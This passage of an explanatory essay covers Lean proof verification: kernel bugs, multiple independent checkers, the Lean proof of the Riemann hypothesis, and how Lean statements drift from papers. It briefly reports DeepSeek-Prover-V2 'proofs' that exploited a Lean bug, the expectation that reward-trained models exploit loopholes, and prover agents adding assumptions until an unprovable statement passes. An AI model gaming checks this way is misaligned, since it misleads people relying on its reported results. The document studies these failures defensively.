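People who distrust a single kernel can run a second one. The main alternative, nanoda, was written by a different author in another programming language. It checked the place that the official kernel skipped, but a week-old version of nanoda had an unrelated bug that made it wrongly accept a certain kind of expression, and the false proof had that kind of expression in that place. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence, though he can't rule out that the AI model had seen a report of the nanoda bug.

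Lawrence Paulson, who has worked on proof assistants for decades, wrote in *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026) that he knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that got past a proof assistant's kernel. He compared the second checker to a spare car that breaks down along with the first. But two days later, de Moura reported that an OpenAI researcher had used an AI system specialised in security to find more bugs in the official kernel, and that the independent checker nanoda caught all of them. A third checker, lean4lean, had the same bug that Kumar exploited, because its authors had copied that part of the official design.

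A second checker catches most false proofs if its errors are independent of the first one's, which is more likely if nobody copied the code. Independence protects less well against an adversary than against accidents, because somebody who knows the bugs in both checkers can write a proof that exploits them, as happened here. Keeping both checkers up to date helps against adversaries too.

### Checkers with their own proofs

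AI systems had become very good at finding such bugs, and Lean's September release fixed three more that adversarial testing with AI had uncovered. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) says he wanted a checker formally proved never to accept a proof of a false statement. Under his supervision, Claude, Anthropic's AI model, wrote both the checker, called con-leche, and a proof that everything it accepts has an interpretation in set theory. If set theory is consistent, con-leche can't accept a contradiction unless there is an error in the machinery that runs it.

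That machinery includes the compiler, the program that turns con-leche's source code into something a computer can run. To reduce this risk, Breitner had AI translate con-leche into Rust, another programming language, and proved that the translation, con-ron, follows the same checking procedure. If Lean's compiler caused con-leche to accept a false proof, con-ron would probably reject it. Users can now run the official kernel and four others with a single command (de Moura, 2026, *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*). Con-leche is also fast, checking all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds.

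This is somewhat circular, since the official Lean kernel checked con-leche's correctness proof. A kernel bug would matter only if that proof depended on it, which seems unlikely unless somebody arranged it. People still have to read the statement being proved and decide whether it means what they want.

It is less clear how often AI models exploit bugs without being told to. Breitner writes that he has seen no AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless someone explicitly asked it to. Ammanamanchi and colleagues describe at least three "proofs" by DeepSeek-Prover-V2 that relied on an older bug in a Lean command, which made Lean report success although the theorem had never gone through the kernel's normal check. The same group expects that models trained by trial and error will find and exploit any loophole that earns more reward. Both accounts can be right, since training can reinforce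 a trick without the model planning to cheat, and this bug was outside the kernel.

Kumar's proof didn't fool people for long either. According to a comment on *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug?*, anyone who reviewed it, including Claude, could find the cheat. The commenter had bet that, within a year, a false Lean proof would survive scrutiny by both people and AI.

### The Riemann hypothesis

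The largest test of these tools came on November 20, 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis concerns where the zeta function equals zero, and it has deep consequences for how prime numbers are distributed. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean. Alpöge published only a four-page note with it because Claude's attempts at a written version came to over 250,000 pages, as Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports.

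The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof the next day, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), after going through Buzzard's four questions. The statement, only a few lines long, was already in Mathlib, where experts in Lean and number theory had examined it. It is that if the zeta function is zero at s, and s is neither 1 nor one of the known zeros −2, −4, −6 and so on, then the real part of s is 1/2. Dozens of people compiled the code and got the same exported proof. Comparator and a similar tool in con-leche confirmed that the theorem was identical to Mathlib's statement.

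To rule out a kernel bug, the communities ran several checkers. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, logged the results on the day of the release:

| Checker | Relation to the official kernel | Result by 22:05 UTC |
|---|---|---|
| leanchecker | The official kernel, run again on each file | Accepted all 175,187 files |
| nanoda | Separate program | Accepted in 28 minutes |
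| lean4lean | Closely follows the official design | Accepted all files, five after a rerun |
| con-leche, newest version | Separate program with a correctness proof | Accepted in 3 minutes |
| con-leche and con-ron, older versions | Separate programs with correctness proofs | No verdict |

The five reruns were for computations that had hit lean4lean's default step limit. The older versions of con-leche and con-ron didn't support one kind of definition in the proof, so they neither accepted nor rejected the proof. This is a safe way for a checker to fail, because it delays acceptance without accepting anything false. A current version of con-ron had accepted the proof by the time of the joint statement.

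These checkers aren't fully independent, since lean4lean follows the official kernel and con-ron is a translation of con-leche. But a false proof would have had to pass nanoda, the official kernel and a checker with a correctness proof. The checks used only three standard axioms and ran on exported data, where malicious code in the original files couldn't interfere. This is extremely strong evidence, and the Riemann hypothesis counts as proved.

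On the same day, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a 940-page draft in which Alessandro Masullo claimed to prove the generalised Riemann hypothesis. Masullo wrote it without AI, and one expert had been reading it for months. About eight hours after posting the draft, Vakil added a note saying that several people had used AI models to find problems in it (Torres, 2026, *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*).

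The two cases show the difference between confirming a flaw and establishing that there are none. AI readers could raise specific objections to the draft within hours, and an expert can examine each one. If they had raised none, the draft would still have been in doubt, because such readers miss many errors in long proofs. The reported problems don't settle whether the proof fails either, because some may be repairable. The Lean proof is far longer and almost nobody understands it, but the checkers produced a clear result within a day.

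The checker's verdict doesn't show why the theorem is true. According to Torres, Terry Tao ranks proofs by how "digested" they are and puts this one at the undigested end. Benjamin Friedman argues in *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026) that believing a result because Lean accepts it is basically an appeal to authority. This is true for most people, but anyone with a computer that has about 100 gigabytes of memory can repeat the check. Few readers could check a difficult written proof themselves.

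Even external checking may get harder as proofs grow. De Moura mentions one Lean project with over 50 million lines and proposals for libraries with more than a billion, and says the current way of running external checkers won't scale to projects of that size.

### What OpenAI's 722 papers can and can't show

The Riemann hypothesis was an unusually favourable case, since the statement was short and experts had already examined it. OpenAI's release of October 6 was more varied. It contained 722 papers, which OpenAI sorted into 372 groups, roughly one for each problem. Quanta Magazine counts 377 results, perhaps because a few groups contain more than one. Buzzard says that about 45% of the papers (about 325) came with Lean code, but he also refers to 290 theorems with code. The two figures are compatible if some theorems are spread over several papers.

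For about 38 of the 290 theorems, or 13%, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra question open since 1960, in full generality, but its Lean code proves only a corollary. OpenAI never claimed otherwise, but a reader who noticed only that the paper "comes with Lean" could easily be misled. For many of the other papers, nobody had gone through all four questions by mid-November, although Buzzard saw no reason to expect failures.

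The three papers that OpenAI withdrew had no Lean code, but this is very weak evidence that Lean code makes a paper more reliable. OpenAI withdrew all three because of a single sign error, and since about 55% of the papers have no Lean code, an error placed at random would fall in one of those papers more than half the time. A better reason to trust the formalised results is that Lean's kernel checks their proofs, though this only supports a paper's main theorem if the code states that theorem.

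Readers also can't tell from the release how often the model's proofs are wrong. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems and released results on fewer than a tenth of them, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). The model may have failed on the rest, or produced proofs that OpenAI rejected. The known errors in the released papers are those that someone happened to look for, such as the nontrivial mistakes that OSVerify found in 11 of them. *OpenAI Math Collection* (Fortnow, 2026) quotes OpenAI's warning that "some of the unformalized results could have issues". To estimate an error rate, experts would have to review a random sample of papers, with and without Lean code, and nobody seems to have done this.

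### Statements that drift from the original

*PAPER2LEAN* (Bai, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a better estimate of how often Lean statements fail to match their source. The team built a system of AI agents that translates whole research papers into Lean, and ran it on 20 papers about mathematical optimisation. All 20 translations compiled with no gaps in the proofs. Four experts then compared the Lean statements with the papers, two to each paper, and judged 473 of 494 items (95.7%) faithful. The figures for the individual papers add up to 473 of 497, so the number of unfaithful items may be 24 rather than 21.

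The errors were concentrated in seven of the 20 papers. If they had been spread at random, about 13 papers would have had at least one. In the worst paper, 6 of 24 items were unfaithful. A high average over many papers therefore gives little assurance about any single one.

The system's design suggests how some of these errors arise. One agent checks each statement against the paper before others try to prove it. If the proving agents fail repeatedly, they may add assumptions they consider missing. Sometimes the paper did leave out an assumption, but in one example the agents assumed key facts they were supposed to prove. This is another form of resampling until a test passes. Because the kernel never accepts a wrong proof, the agents can make progress on an unprovable statement only by changing it, and the main safeguard against that is a fallible language model.

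Test problems for AI provers have similar faults. Ammanamanchi and colleagues ran automatic checks on 13 versions of five Lean benchmarks, about 10,000 problems in total. The checks raised 4,833 warnings, of which 398 (399 in one of their counts) came with a mechanical proof that something was wrong, such as a counterexample. Many warnings concern Lean's conventions for arithmetic. For natural numbers, Lean sets both 2/0 and 2 − 3 to 0. Because 0 − 1 is also 0, the claim "n − 1 is less than n" is false for n = 0. The versions overlap, so 398 out of 10,000 isn't an error rate. The checks also can't detect a provable statement that differs from the intended one.

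Language models can help check whether a Lean statement matches the paper it formalizes. Venturim, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *What Has Actually Been Proved?*, built a tool in which a language model makes this comparison and an ordinary program separately traces whether the statement's proof is complete. The model isn't given the result of the trace, so its mistakes can't cause an unproved statement to be marked as proved.

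One subtle mismatch in their data involves a theorem from a paper on arithmetic progressions. The theorem states that a single constant works in every case. The Lean version uses nearly the same words in a different order, introducing the constant after the case is fixed. The constant may therefore differ from case to case, which makes the claim much weaker.

The tool classified 98 items from three projects with about 92% accuracy using either of two models, but the models made opposite errors. When Gemini 3.8 Flash classified a paper's result as fully formalised, it was wrong 18% of the time. GPT-6 Sol never made this error, but it identified only about half of the fully formalised results. GPT-6 Sol's errors are preferable for someone deciding whether to trust a theorem, though these rates are rough because only seven items were fully formalised.

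None of this helps if the author wrote something other than what they meant in the paper, because a verifier that has only the text can't detect the difference.

### A correct theorem with a different proof

Even when a formal statement matches the original claim, checking its formal proof does not check the written proof. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, give the example of a claim that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. A written "proof" consists of factoring the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)² and claiming that both factors are nonnegative. The factorisation is wrong, since at x = 0 the polynomial is 1 and the product is −1. When they asked a chatbot to put this argument into Lean, the chatbot found the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and returned a valid proof that Lean accepted, but the written proof is still wrong.

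Bastounis and colleagues found the same kind of mismatch in OpenAI's proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can break down in finite time. A lemma in the written proof bounds a certain function using four more derivatives of the input than of the output. The closest Lean theorem uses five more, so it is weaker. Elsewhere, the Lean code proves a different bound by a substantially different argument. Bastounis and colleagues don't claim that the written proof is wrong, and they accept that the Lean code establishes the main theorem.

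Someone who only needs to know whether the theorem is true can rely on the Lean proof. But the lemma with four derivatives has not been machine-checked, so the Lean proof gives no assurance to someone who wants to use that lemma in their own work, or to a student who learns the subject from the written version.

Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can resolve every ambiguity in mathematical writing, and that the general problem is harder than deciding whether programs stop. So no translator can be guaranteed to be faithful on all texts. An expert or a good model can still compare a particular lemma with its Lean version, which is how Bastounis and colleagues found these mismatches.

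Lean can still help to check a written proof if it gets one small step at a time. Suppose the proof derives b from a, and then c from b. A strong prover might show directly that a implies c, which leaves an error in either step undetected. *FaithSieve* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) splits written proofs into single steps and has a model translate the suspicious ones into Lean separately. Another check scores how well each translation matches the original, and the system uses Lean's result only if the match is close. On 350 olympiad problems, this identified the first wrong step, or correctly found none, 81% of the time, compared with 72% when the same model read the proofs directly. On 200 university-level problems, the figures were 84.5% and 75%. Although Lean's kernel is exact, the method's accuracy still depends on the models that select and translate the steps.
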